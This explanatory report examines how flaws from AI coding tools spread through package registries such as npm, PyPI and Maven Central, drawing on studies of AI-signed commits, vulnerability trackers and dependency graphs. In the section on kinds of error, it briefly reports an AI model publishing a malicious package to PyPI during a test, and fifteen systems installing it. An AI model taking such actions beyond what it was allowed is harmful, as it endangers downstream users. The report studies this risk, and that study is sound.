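# How fast errors from AI coding tools spread through shared software

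## How does a flaw in one piece of software get into others?

Most modern software is assembled from parts that other people wrote. A package is a reusable part that its authors publish under a name and version number. They upload it to a registry, a public store that anyone can download from. JavaScript programmers mostly use npm (the name covers both the registry and the program that installs from it), and Python programmers use the Python Package Index, or PyPI. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM*, Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues counted 2,663,681 packages on npm at the end of October 2022, in nearly 29 million versions.

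Sharing code this way saves a lot of work, but a mistake in one package can turn up in everything built on it. Some of those mistakes now come from coding assistants, the AI tools that write or suggest code, and from coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands by themselves. Researchers have rarely tracked a single AI-made flaw from package to package, so estimates of how fast one would spread have to rely on flaws that people made and on what is known about package networks in general.

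### From a list of dependencies to a running service

An imaginary JavaScript project, a small web service, sends appointment reminders for a dental clinic. Its programmer uses existing packages for date arithmetic and email instead of writing that code herself, and she names both packages in the project's manifest, a settings file called package.json. The packages a project uses are its dependencies. These two are direct dependencies because the project names them. The mail package has its own dependencies, and those have more. These further packages are the service's transitive dependencies, and the service is a dependent of all the packages, both direct and transitive.

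Pinckney and colleagues worked out the full set of dependencies for 696,419 npm packages and found an average of about 168 per package. Most of these are typically transitive, meaning they are dependencies of other dependencies. A programmer who chooses two packages can easily be running code from a hundred others she has never heard of.

Next to each name the manifest carries a version constraint, the rule that fixes which versions the project accepts. Version numbers have three parts, and npm asks authors to use them as signals. A bug fix raises the last digit, a new feature that breaks nothing raises the middle one, and a change that will break existing users' code raises the first. If the programmer starts from version 1.4.2 of the mail package, she has three common ways to write the constraint:

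| Constraint | Takes 1.4.3 (bug fix)? | Takes 1.5.0 (new feature)? | Takes 2.0.0 (breaking change)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact: 1.4.2 | no | no | no |
| tilde: ~1.4.2 | yes | no | no |
| caret: ^1.4.2 | yes | yes | no |

Python also lets a project accept a range of versions, but uses different symbols. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* gives the example "foo>=1.3", which accepts version 1.3 of a package called foo and anything later. The scheme always depends on authors judging their own changes correctly. npm, for example, does not check whether a release labeled as a bug fix is harmless.

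When the programmer first installs her dependencies, npm picks a version of each from the registry that satisfies its constraint, normally the newest, and then does the same for their dependencies. An older page of npm's documentation gives an example in which package A depends on B, and B depends on C. As soon as B's author publishes version 0.0.2, a fresh install of A includes it, even though nobody has changed A. A's author can require an exact version of B, but B's author controls the constraint on C because it is in B's manifest.

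A lockfile is meant to stop this drift. It is a second file, which npm writes during installation, and it lists the exact version of every package in the tree, including transitive ones, with the download address and a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents. According to npm's *package-lock.json*, it is intended to make later installs produce an identical tree, even if the registry has changed since. The programmer stores the lockfile with her code so that her colleagues and servers install what she installed.

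Each time the programmer saves a change to the project's shared repository, a server automatically fetches the code, installs the dependencies, runs the tests and, if they pass, puts the new version of the reminder service online. npm has a command for such builds, "npm ci", which installs only what the lockfile lists, stops with an error if the lockfile and the manifest disagree, and never rewrites either of them. With this command, a new release of the mail package can enter the reminder service only after a person or program updates the lockfile. In a project without a lockfile, the next fresh install may bring in the new release, so these settings largely determine how long a release takes to arrive.

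Updating lockfiles is tedious, so many projects have a bot start the process. Dependabot is the bot built into GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's shared code. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates* describes how the bot reads the manifest, looks for outdated packages and opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval. A person then checks that the tests pass, reads the release notes and merges the change. Since July 2026, the bot has by default waited three days after a new release before proposing it, except for security updates. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that this waiting period, called a cooldown, gives maintainers and users time to catch a broken or compromised release.

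After the merge, the automated build runs once more and the clinic's patients get their reminders from a service with new code in it.

### What counts as an error by an AI tool

The simplest case is a flaw in code that the tool wrote. It may be an ordinary bug or a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use. Vulnerabilities are easier to trace because many are listed in a public catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE. *Vibe Security Radar*, Georgia Tech SSLab's tracker of CVEs introduced by AI-written code, lists one in a program called MyTube. A stranger could become an administrator through the program's passkey registration form. The tracker attributes the faulty code to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

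A tool can also write sound code but pick the wrong package to go with it. Coding agents now choose dependencies on their own, and Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, found that they often declare a stale version, one that keeps the project from getting the latest release, because they recall it from training data. For example, if version 2.34.2 of the Python package requests is out, a manifest that requires exactly 2.31.0 is stale, but one that accepts 2.31.0 or anything later is not. A stale version is not necessarily vulnerable. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that when agents added or updated a dependency in popular GitHub projects, they selected a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time. Agents can also choose a hallucinated package, one that the model made up and that no registry holds, which Sharma and colleagues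 illustrate with the name numpyfast. An attacker can then register the name and put malicious code under it.

Finally, an agent may directly do something harmful. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI during a security test that the testers had mistakenly connected to the open internet. Fifteen systems installed the package.

This report doesn't cover attacks by people who merely use AI. If a criminal has a chatbot write malware and then uploads it, neither the criminal nor the tool has made an error in the relevant sense. The hallucinated package is a borderline case. The agent's reliance on a made-up name is an AI error, but the attacker's upload under that name is an ordinary attack that the error made possible.

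### Inherited flaws and repeated flaws

Any of these errors can reach other software through dependencies, becoming an inherited flaw. Pinckney and colleagues describe a case from npm that predates today's coding agents. The package ssri, which checks that downloaded files are intact, had a weakness that let specially crafted text slow a program down badly. Version 5.2.2 was meant to fix this, but the worst-case running time, which had grown with the square of the text's length, now grew exponentially. Because the developers had labeled the release a bug fix, any tilde or caret constraint on the previous version allowed it, and ssri had 23 million downloads a week. A faulty fix from an AI coding assistant would spread the same way.

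A repeated flaw can appear in projects that have no package in common. For example, two programmers who have never met might each ask an assistant for a script that emails customers and get code with the same flaw. The flaw is then written separately in each project and doesn't spread between them. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports the same weakness, template injection, in email scripts that three different models wrote from identical prompts. Template injection means that text from outside is treated as part of the message template, where it can carry instructions.

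A flaw can spread by both routes. If one of those programmers publishes her script as a package, every project that depends on it inherits what the assistant wrote. An outdated version can also spread both ways. Many agents may independently recall the same old version number, and a package that requires an old version of a dependency imposes that version on downstream projects.

### Counting the exposed

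For an inherited flaw, the delay before a given dependent is exposed has three parts:

**time to exposure = time to merge + time to release + time to adoption**

Time to merge runs from when the tool produces the code until the package's maintainers accept it into the main codebase. Any review happens during this time. The merged code then waits for the next published version, which on npm often comes quickly. A change that goes into the next release cannot wait longer than the gap between releases. Half of the updates that Pinckney and colleagues examined came within 23 hours of the one before, although a long tail of slow packages raises the average gap to 21 days. Time to adoption runs from publication until the dependent installs the new version.

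Some errors skip stages, such as the merge when an agent publishes a package by itself. An agent that declares a vulnerable version of a dependency exposes the developer's own machine almost at once because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, it immediately builds and runs code on top of that version, before any update bot has checked the project.

Exposure then lasts until somebody notices the flaw, the maintainers publish a fix and the dependent adopts it. The last two steps need to be measured separately. *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes* (2019) found that dependents on outdated versions faced extra migration work even when the package's maintainers had released a fix quickly. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) calls patch publication and patch adoption "distinct problems".

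All this concerns one dependent. For the whole population, with t counted from the day of the flawed release, the number exposed is

**N(t) = R × F(t)**

where R is the number of dependents that could receive the release and F(t) is the share of them that has taken it by time t. A project whose constraint shuts the release out does not belong in R. A project whose constraint admits it but whose lockfile still names the old version does belong in R, and joins F(t) on the day someone renews the lockfile. Once a repair is out, the dependents that have installed it have to come off the total.

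As an example with invented numbers, if R is 4,000 dependents and a quarter of them have updated to the release after a week, then N(7 days) = 4,000 × 0.25 = 1,000.

R is generally easier to find than F(t), because manifests are public and a computer can read them in bulk, while F(t) requires dates. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Maven, the main package system for Java, links vulnerable packages to dependent projects in 44,450 pairs but has usable adoption dates for only 1,677. Those dates show when projects adopted the repair, not when they took in the flaw. An exposed project also may not be harmed, because it may include the faulty code without ever running it. Counts made from dependency lists alone can therefore be too high, a limit that *Original Sin of npm* acknowledges in its own figures.

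For a repeated flaw there is no release to adopt, and the sum is different:

**expected number of flawed copies = number of times the code is requested × chance of the flaw each time**

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that programmers ask assistants for a certain kind of email script 50,000 times in a month, and 2% of the answers contain the hole. The expected number of flawed answers is 50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000. People throw some answers away and correct others in review, so an estimate of the number of flawed projects in use has to count only the flawed code that people keep.

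Both examples involve 1,000 instances of the flaw, but the cleanup is very different. In the inherited case, the maintainers publish one corrected release, and each affected project can be found by looking for the package in its lockfile. In the repeated case, the flaw is in 1,000 separate pieces of code that have different names and are maintained by different people. No manifest connects them, so each one has to be found and fixed separately.

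The second formula also gives only an average, and very different patterns can have the same average. A steady 2% flaw rate produces about 1,000 flawed scripts every month. The average is the same if all 50,000 scripts are flawed one month in fifty and none are flawed in the other months. Which pattern is closer to the truth depends on how correlated the errors are, meaning how much more often they occur together than they would if each were independent. There is certainly some correlation. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that programs from different models fail the same tests far more often than chance would predict.

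## What errors do AI tools put into public code, and how long do they stay?

Estimating how fast AI-made flaws spread requires first knowing how often the tools produce them. Public repositories show which code programmers kept, which laboratory tests can't, but it is hard to tell which of that code AI tools wrote.

Most projects record their history with Git, a program that stores each change as a commit, with an author's name, an email address and a short message. Some AI tools mark their commits. Claude Code, for example, adds a line that names Claude as co-author, and Copilot's coding agent commits under its own account. Researchers search for these marks and examine the code in those commits.

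### Checking the code before and after each commit

For *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), Liu, Widyasari and colleagues searched GitHub's public activity from January 2024 to March 2026 for commits signed by AI coding tools. They kept repositories with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity), then scanned each repository's full history. This left 302,579 commits signed by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin in 6,299 repositories.

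For each commit, the study compared every changed source file just before and just after the change, using static analysis tools, which look for known bad patterns in code without running it. An issue counted as introduced if it appeared only in the later version, on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed if it appeared only in the earlier version. This avoids attributing older problems in the same file to the AI tool. The analysis covered Python, JavaScript and TypeScript but skipped tests and configuration files, so it would miss a bad choice of package in a manifest.

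Liu and colleagues found 484,366 issues that AI coding tools had introduced. Of these, 89.3% were maintainability problems, such as unused variables or an error handler that silently discards every error. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, which can make a program fail when it runs, and more than four fifths of those were references to something the code never defined. The remaining 4.7% were security issues, most commonly a file path built in a way that may let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

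The nearly half a million issues were concentrated in only 27,677 commits, about 9% of those studied, at an average of 17.5 each. Correctness issues came from 1,650 commits (0.5% of those studied) and security issues from 5,142 (1.7%). The number of affected commits matters more for spread than the number of issues, because the issues in one commit normally enter the same release and spread together.

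The share of commits with at least one issue was 7.5% for GitHub Copilot, 9.4% for Devin, 10.9% for Cursor, 11.5% for Claude and 14.8% for Gemini. These figures can't be used to rank the tools. Liu and colleagues point out that people use the tools differently and in different projects, and a larger commit also has more room for issues.

AI commits also fixed 439,817 maintainability problems, slightly more than the 432,748 they added. But they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Any growing project would normally gain some issues, whoever writes the code, but growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the same commits fixed about as many maintainability problems as they added. The count also favors the tools, because deleting a function counts as fixing every issue in it. Liu and colleagues suggest that assistants are good at repetitive tidying and weaker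 at changes that require understanding what the program does.

Static analysis also raises false alarms. Two of the researchers checked 99 reported issues by hand and found that 14, about one in seven, were false alarms. The sample is too small to show whether security warnings are wrong more often than other warnings. Even a real security issue may not be a vulnerability yet. In a program called hysteria2, Copilot wrote a system command with an unsafe setting that an attacker could exploit only if outside text reached the command. A developer later removed the setting.

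In an older study, *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for programmers' comments containing phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and analysed the code that followed. More than 90% of their 7,703 files were attributed to ChatGPT. Their static analysis tool found 4,241 weaknesses of 77 kinds, but none in 87.9% of the code. Python had the highest rates of weaknesses, at 16.2% to 18.5% depending on the AI tool, compared with 8.7% to 9.0% for JavaScript and 2.5% to 7.1% for TypeScript.

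That leaves about 12% with a weakness. This figure isn't comparable to the 1.7% of commits with a security issue in Liu and colleagues' data, because a file can hold much more code than a commit changes, the analysis tools were different, and the AI models of early 2024 are now old. Schreiber and Tippe also took a single snapshot, so they couldn't measure how long the weaknesses lasted.

### How long the issues stay

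Liu and colleagues looked for each introduced issue in the latest version of its repository. They could track 464,900 issues, and 105,364 of them, or 22.7%, were still there. One might expect the share to shrink with age, but it doesn't do so steadily:

| Time since the issue appeared | Issues tracked | Still present | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| less than 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
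| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| more than 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |

Each row covers a different set of issues, not one set followed over time. The oldest issues come from a period when the tools and the projects using them were different. Issues also cluster in commits, so a few large commits, rewritten or left alone, can move a row by several points.

The table suggests that most issues that get removed are removed early. Nearly four in five of the issues less than three months old were already gone, and the share was similar in the older groups. An issue that survives its first weeks may well stay for a long time.

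How long an error stays varies widely. In ArchiveBox, a developer fixed a faulty error handler from Claude Code within hours. An undefined variable that Devin put into firecrawl lasted 42 days, and a possible security hole in a database query that Copilot wrote for Microsoft's data-formulator lasted several weeks. In December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit to crewAI's tools, which can leave a program waiting forever. The error was still there when Liu and colleagues checked. If a package is updated often, a flaw that lasts 42 days can be included in many releases.

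The true survival rate is probably higher than 22.7%. The study counted issues as resolved if someone deleted or completely rewrote the file they were in. Liu and colleagues also collected commits from side branches, where developers try out changes, and an issue on a branch that never joined the main code would be missing from the latest version even though nobody had fixed it. Their hand check also suggests a higher rate. Its published accuracy figures imply that 48 of the 99 issues were still in place, about twice the overall share, although the sample is too small to be conclusive.

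Ordinary lines of AI code disappear much more slowly. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines that merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories, weighting each pull request equally so that a few huge ones wouldn't dominate. After at least five months, later commits had changed or deleted 24% of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and 38% of those from Devin. Faulty lines presumably disappear sooner than sound ones, especially when a checking tool flags them, but repairs alone would have to be very thorough to remove 77% of issues from code that otherwise changes this little.

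### Would people have made fewer mistakes?

Liu and colleagues didn't compare AI commits with human ones, because they couldn't be sure that people wrote the unsigned commits. Researchers who have compared the two mostly find that AI code does about as well as human code, or somewhat better.

Rahman and colleagues compared agent and human code within the same repositories. At any given time, a line written by an agent was about 17% less likely to change than one written by a human, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when every line counted equally. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the later changes to agent code and 32.5% of those to human code. These results don't support the idea that agent code is disposable, but a line may go unchanged either because it is correct or because nobody has found the mistake in it.

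*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the pull requests that caused them and found mostly no significant difference between agents and people. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of agent patches and 7.40% of human ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found passwords or keys written directly into the code in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was higher than the human rate, at 3.3%, while Codex and Cursor were at 0.5%. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared likely AI code with similar human code and found security differences that depended on the programming language.

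People choose which jobs to give an agent, so even a comparison within one project may compare different kinds of tasks. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found that bug fixes made up 27% of Devin's pull requests but 46% of the commits it made directly. Sampling only pull requests therefore gives a different mix of work from sampling commits.

Rahman and colleagues drew their human code from AIDev, a widely used dataset. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) warns that the dataset's 6,618 supposedly human pull requests may contain AI-written code. Any such mixing would make the human and AI groups look more alike than they are.

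If an agent lets a team merge twice as many changes, the same error rate produces twice as many errors and leaves people more code to review. Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), found no record of human review for 61.4% of agent pull requests. When people do review the code, the delay may be short. Of the five agents in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Claude Code had the longest median wait for a first human review, at 12.6 hours. Many AI-written changes are therefore probably merged within hours or days.

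### Tracing known vulnerabilities back to AI

Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar starts with known vulnerabilities and traces them back to the commits that may have introduced them. It is named after vibe coding, in which a programmer describes what a program should do and accepts the AI's code without reading it closely. The Radar team collects security advisories, which are public notices describing vulnerabilities, and looks for the commit that fixed each one. The team then uses Git to find the earlier commit that last changed each line the fix replaced. If that earlier commit carries an AI signature, the team uses a language model to identify the vulnerability and then assess whether the commit caused it.

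This works best when the flaw is a bad line, and less well when something is missing, such as a password check, because the fix may then add lines without replacing any. The team also can't trace a vulnerability that has no public fix. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories that Georgia Tech SSLab had scanned by March 24, 2026, came with a public fix.

The team had confirmed 74 cases by March 20, 2026 (the date is from *VibeGuard*, 2026). Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* rates 14 of them critical and 25 high in severity. About 18 dated from seven months of 2025, 6 from January 2026, 15 from February and 35 from the first 20 days of March. On March 24, when its published coverage ends, the Radar listed 78 cases, about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 advisories that had a fix to trace.

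Hanqing Zhao, the Radar's founder, thinks the real number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, he cites OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose developers rely heavily on vibe coding. It had more than 300 advisories, but the Radar team could confirm only about 20 cases because the developers had removed most of the AI signatures.

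There are certainly more cases than the Radar detects, but the multiplier is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. OpenClaw is an unusual project to generalize from, and nobody knows how many of its other 280 or so vulnerabilities an AI tool wrote. Some vulnerabilities also never get a public identifier, so studies of advisories can't count them.

### Why the count rose so quickly

March's 35 cases were nearly six times January's and about fourteen times the monthly average for 2025. Greater use of AI must account for part of this. In projects with at least one AI-signed commit, Khosravani and Mockus found that the signed share of all commits, excluding those by ordinary bots, grew from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The two series don't match month by month because a vulnerability enters the Radar's count only after someone finds and fixes it, so many of the March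 cases must have come from code written earlier.

Advisories of every kind were also becoming more common. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted about 300 GitHub-reviewed advisories a month from 2023 to 2025, and between 1,366 and 1,704 a month from March to July 2026. Relative to those totals, the Radar's cases rose from a little under 1 per hundred advisories in 2025 to between 2 and 2.6 per hundred in March 2026. The comparison is rough because the Radar also uses other databases, but by this measure the increase was two- or threefold rather than fourteenfold.

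Clearer signatures probably explain some of the remaining rise. Copilot's inline suggestions, which complete a line as the programmer types, leave no trace in a commit. As programmers move to agents that sign their work, flaws that could not have been traced to an AI tool before are now counted. Zhao says that Claude Code and Copilot make up most of the cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures. Nobody has measured how much of the rise comes from this change.

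One project, OpenClaw, also supplied about 20 of the 74 cases and five of the ten most recent entries on the Radar's list in late March. More AI code, more advisories and better signatures could together explain the trend even if AI-written code had not become more dangerous, but the Radar's figures can't rule out that it has.

Later counts will be even harder to interpret, because AI tools now find vulnerabilities on a large scale. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that 21 organizations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical CVEs in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The surge began in April, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, so it can't explain the Radar's numbers for March. But a tracker that kept counting through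 the summer would have picked up many flaws only because more AI tools were being used to search for them.

Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* shows that CVE counts have risen steadily since 2017, with growth speeding up in October 2022. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the recent growth to people examining projects they had largely ignored.

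Some CVE entries are false. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an AI invented 54 of the 55 CVEs from one repository, and that the invented ones still reached the US government's database. The Radar should be fairly safe from such inventions because it requires a real commit that fixed the flaw.

### Missing and misleading signatures

Most of these studies depend on signatures, and much AI-written code has none. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 205 repositories in which people had logged their sessions with AI tools. In 57.1% of the repositories, no commit had any sign of AI authorship.

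The number of AI commits a study finds also depends on how it searches. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025, but a search for its account name alone turned up only 3.3% of them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had opened 814,522 pull requests in the AIDev dataset but left its name on just 843 commits. Many projects combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can remove the tool's signature. This probably explains why Codex isn't among the five tools that Liu and colleagues studied.

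Signatures can also credit an AI tool with human work. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, an agent and a person had both contributed in 21.8%, and a person had done everything in 6.2%. Liu and colleagues confirmed the signatures on all 99 commits that they could check by hand, but this confirms only that the tool's name was there. Segal and colleagues dropped 29 of 498 advisories because the "Devin" named in the commit was a human contributor.

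Recognizing AI code by its style might avoid some of these problems. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, a classifier identified which of five agents had submitted a pull request, scoring 97.2% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Telling an agent from a person is a different task, which *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines. The Radar team is building models for the same purpose.

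### Is the flawed code in packages that others install?

The spread of an error depends most on whether other software depends on the flawed code, and better detection would not show that. Liu and colleagues selected repositories by stars, but a popular repository may hold a finished application that nobody builds on. Schreiber and Tippe analysed individual files. Neither study reports which flawed code reached a registry or how many dependents it had there.

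The Radar's list includes both applications and libraries. MyTube is an application, so its flaw probably endangers only the people who run it. PDFME and wolfSSL are libraries, which other programmers build into their own products. The Radar links a flaw in each to Devin. In PDFME, a specially made file could use up a program's memory. The wolfSSL flaw affects encryption on certain small chips, and an attacker needs physical access to the device to exploit it.

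The Radar doesn't report how many dependents either library has. For many of its cases, though, researchers could count dependents from public manifests, because GitHub's reviewed advisories list the affected package and the range of faulty versions.

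## How much software can one flawed package reach?

An inherited flaw can spread to at most R dependents, where R is the number that could receive the flawed release. Researchers estimate R from a dependency graph, a network in which each package is a point and each dependency is a line between two points.

### Counting dependents on a graph

Suppose that a coding assistant puts a flaw into package A, and that six other packages use A directly or indirectly:

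| Package | Depends directly on | Paths that lead to A |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | 1 |
| C | A | 1 |
| D | B | 1 |
| E | B and C | 2 |
| F | C | 1 |
| G | E | 2 |

To find every dependent of A, a program starts with the packages that list A in their manifests, which are B and C. It then looks for packages that list B or C and finds D, E and F. A third round finds G, and a fourth finds nothing new, so A reaches six packages.

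Multiplying the number of dependents at each round counts some packages more than once. A has two direct dependents, B and C, and each of those has two of its own, but the second round contains three packages rather than four because E depends on both B and C. G depends on E, so it is also counted twice, and the total comes to eight when only six packages depend on A directly or indirectly. The program avoids this by marking each package the first time it comes up.

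Real dependency graphs have far more of these crossings. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Demystifying the Vulnerability Propagation and Its Evolution via Dependency Trees* that an average of about eight different paths connected an npm package to each vulnerable package among its dependencies.

Reach on the graph differs from R. It can include dependents whose version constraints exclude the flawed release, and it omits software that isn't published in a registry, such as the dental clinic's reminder service. The omission may be large. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the most widespread vulnerability in lodash, a collection of general-purpose JavaScript functions, affected 79,459 npm packages in their data. They also cite an estimate that a lodash vulnerability put 4.35 million GitHub projects at risk.

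### Reach on npm

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped npm as of April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages and about 4.5 million direct dependencies. The five packages with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents, or 20% to 25% of the registry. Only about 24,500 packages, fewer than 4% of the total, reached at least ten others. A flaw in a package picked at random would probably reach very few others, so the damage from an AI tool's mistake depends heavily on which package contains it.

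Anyone who installed an average npm package in 2018 was trusting about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers, the people with the right to publish new versions. The average package had 1.3 direct dependencies in 2011 and 2.8 in 2018, but its transitive dependencies grew much faster. The average number of trusted maintainers almost doubled in three years, although the 10,000 most popular packages averaged only about 20. Pinckney and colleagues found an average of about 168 dependencies in 2022, but they studied a different set of packages, so their figure gives only a rough idea of later growth.

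Zimmermann and colleagues also put the average reach of an npm package at about 230 other packages. Across a whole registry, the average number of dependents must equal the average number of dependencies, because each pair in which one package depends on the other adds one to both totals. An average of 230 dependents and an average of 80 dependencies can't both be right for the same set of packages, so the counts for individual packages are safer to use.

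The number of maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages through the ones they published also grew, from 59 in 2015 to 391 in 2018. Twenty maintainers together could reach more than half of npm. If one of them gave a coding agent publishing rights, the agent could repeat a mistake across several widely used packages.

The 2018 map connects package names and ignores versions. Liu, Chen and colleagues worked out which versions npm would actually install, for 10.9 million versions of 1.15 million packages at the end of 2020. They found that 24.8% of versions and 20% of packages inherited at least one known vulnerability, and that all of these vulnerabilities came from just 294 packages. Even in their latest version, 16% of packages inherited a vulnerability.

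The vulnerability that affected the most versions was in set-value, a small package for changing values inside JavaScript objects. It was in the dependencies of 948,208 versions from 73,947 packages. The lodash vulnerability that affected 79,459 packages ranked second by versions but reached a larger share of npm's packages, 6.9%. That is still well below the 20% to 25% that the top packages reached in the 2018 map. The two studies covered different packages and years, but a count limited to dependents that would install a vulnerable version should be lower.

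npm has since grown a great deal. Pu, Ying and Gu (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, counted 3,267,273 packages and 34.7 million versions at the end of 2024, nearly five times as many packages as in 2018. If the most-used packages had kept their share of the registry, each would now have somewhere between 650,000 and 800,000 dependents, but that is an extrapolation and not a count.

### Maven Central and other registries

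The pattern is similar in Maven Central, the main public registry for Java. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) examined about 4.1 million releases from an August 2024 snapshot. Only 1% had a known vulnerability in their own code, but another 46.8% inherited one from a dependency.

They also took the 1,411 packages that had ever had a vulnerable release and counted their dependents in the full snapshot of 14.5 million releases. On average, a package had 17,993 dependents one step away and 142,948 two steps away. These dependents are releases, not packages, so a project that publishes often is counted many times. The search also covered dependents of every version of a package, not just the vulnerable ones, so it probably includes many that used a sound version. The counts varied widely, and 292 of the packages had no dependents.

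As on npm, much of Maven Central depends on a few packages. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) found that these were mostly testing frameworks and general-purpose utilities. The study's sample started from the 5,000 packages with the most dependents, which makes them look more dominant than they would in the whole registry. A testing framework normally runs on developers' machines and build servers and isn't part of the finished product, so a flaw in one could reach thousands of projects without reaching their users.

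For a comparison across registries, Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, counted the dependencies of 50 popular projects in each of ten registries. Six of them show the range:

| Registry (language) | Direct dependencies | Transitive dependencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 30.9 | 52.8 | 83.7 |
| Maven Central (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 | 80.3 |
| Go Modules (Go) | 7.7 | 27.3 | 34.9 |
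| crates.io (Rust) | 13.7 | 15.1 | 28.8 |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 4.7 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.2 |

Arafat concludes that a direct dependency brings in far more transitive ones in Maven Central than in npm. The study's counting rules favor that result, because they included development dependencies (the tools programmers use while writing a package) for npm, but only what a program needs to compile and run for Maven. With 50 projects per registry, a few very large ones also change the averages a lot. The total dependency counts are more informative and suggest that a Python project is exposed to fewer packages than a JavaScript or Java one.

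PyPI's low figure, though, leaves out the libraries from other languages that many Python packages copy into their own downloads, because no manifest lists them. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) identified 39 packages that contained a vulnerable library of this kind and whose Python code could reach the vulnerable function.

### Why reach overstates harm

A package can depend on a flawed one and still be safe. Its version constraint may exclude the flawed release, its code may never call the flawed function, or, if the flaw is a vulnerability, an attacker may have no way to send hostile input to that function.

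A project's version constraints can keep out a release that one of its dependencies would accept. Liu, Chen and colleagues give an example, retold here with invented package names. A project accepts only versions 1.1.x of a package called dates. It also uses a package called calendar, which accepts dates 1.1.0 or any later 1.x version. Installed alone, calendar would get the newest version, 1.2.0. But npm has already installed dates 1.1.0 for the project, and because that version also suits calendar, npm uses it for both. A flaw in 1.2.0 therefore doesn't reach the project, although a simple reading of the manifests would suggest that it does.

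To find out whether a project calls a flawed function, researchers build a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. They start from the project's own functions and follow the calls into its dependencies. If no chain of calls leads to the flawed function, they classify it as unreachable.

*On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023) examined about 3 million package versions released on Maven Central between September 2021 and September 2022. Roughly 40% had a known vulnerability in their dependencies, but only 1.2% of those, or about 14,000 versions, could reach the vulnerable code.

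The call graphs also changed the order of the most serious flaws. One vulnerability in jackson-databind, a package for reading and writing data, was present in the dependencies of 233,430 versions, but only 1,153 of those versions could reach it. A vulnerability in dom4j, which handles XML files, was present for about a fifth as many versions (47,820), but the number that could reach it was higher, at 1,438.

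The 1.2% figure could be too high or too low. Mir and colleagues treated every function that a repair had changed as vulnerable, and almost every function in a package as a possible starting point, and both choices raise the count. But they could mark functions as vulnerable only where they had found the repair, so flaws without a known repair would be missing from the reachable group.

Pu and colleagues found a much smaller reduction on npm, where they traced 27 vulnerabilities. On average, 58% of the package versions that depended directly on a vulnerable package imported any of its code, 46% called at least one of its functions, and 32% called the vulnerable function. Many of the rest did not use the package at all.

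The averages combine packages with very different rates. Of the 396,112 package versions that depended directly on a vulnerable release of lodash, only 11,574, or 2.9%, called the vulnerable function. That function, template, builds text from a pattern and is one of hundreds in lodash. By contrast, 72% of the direct dependents of debug, a package that does little besides print diagnostic messages, called its vulnerable function.

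How far a flaw spreads therefore depends heavily on where it is in the package. In the same data, 60,801 package versions called lodash's map function, which applies an operation to every item in a list. If an AI tool made a mistake in map, about five times as many direct dependents would run the faulty code as if the mistake were in template.

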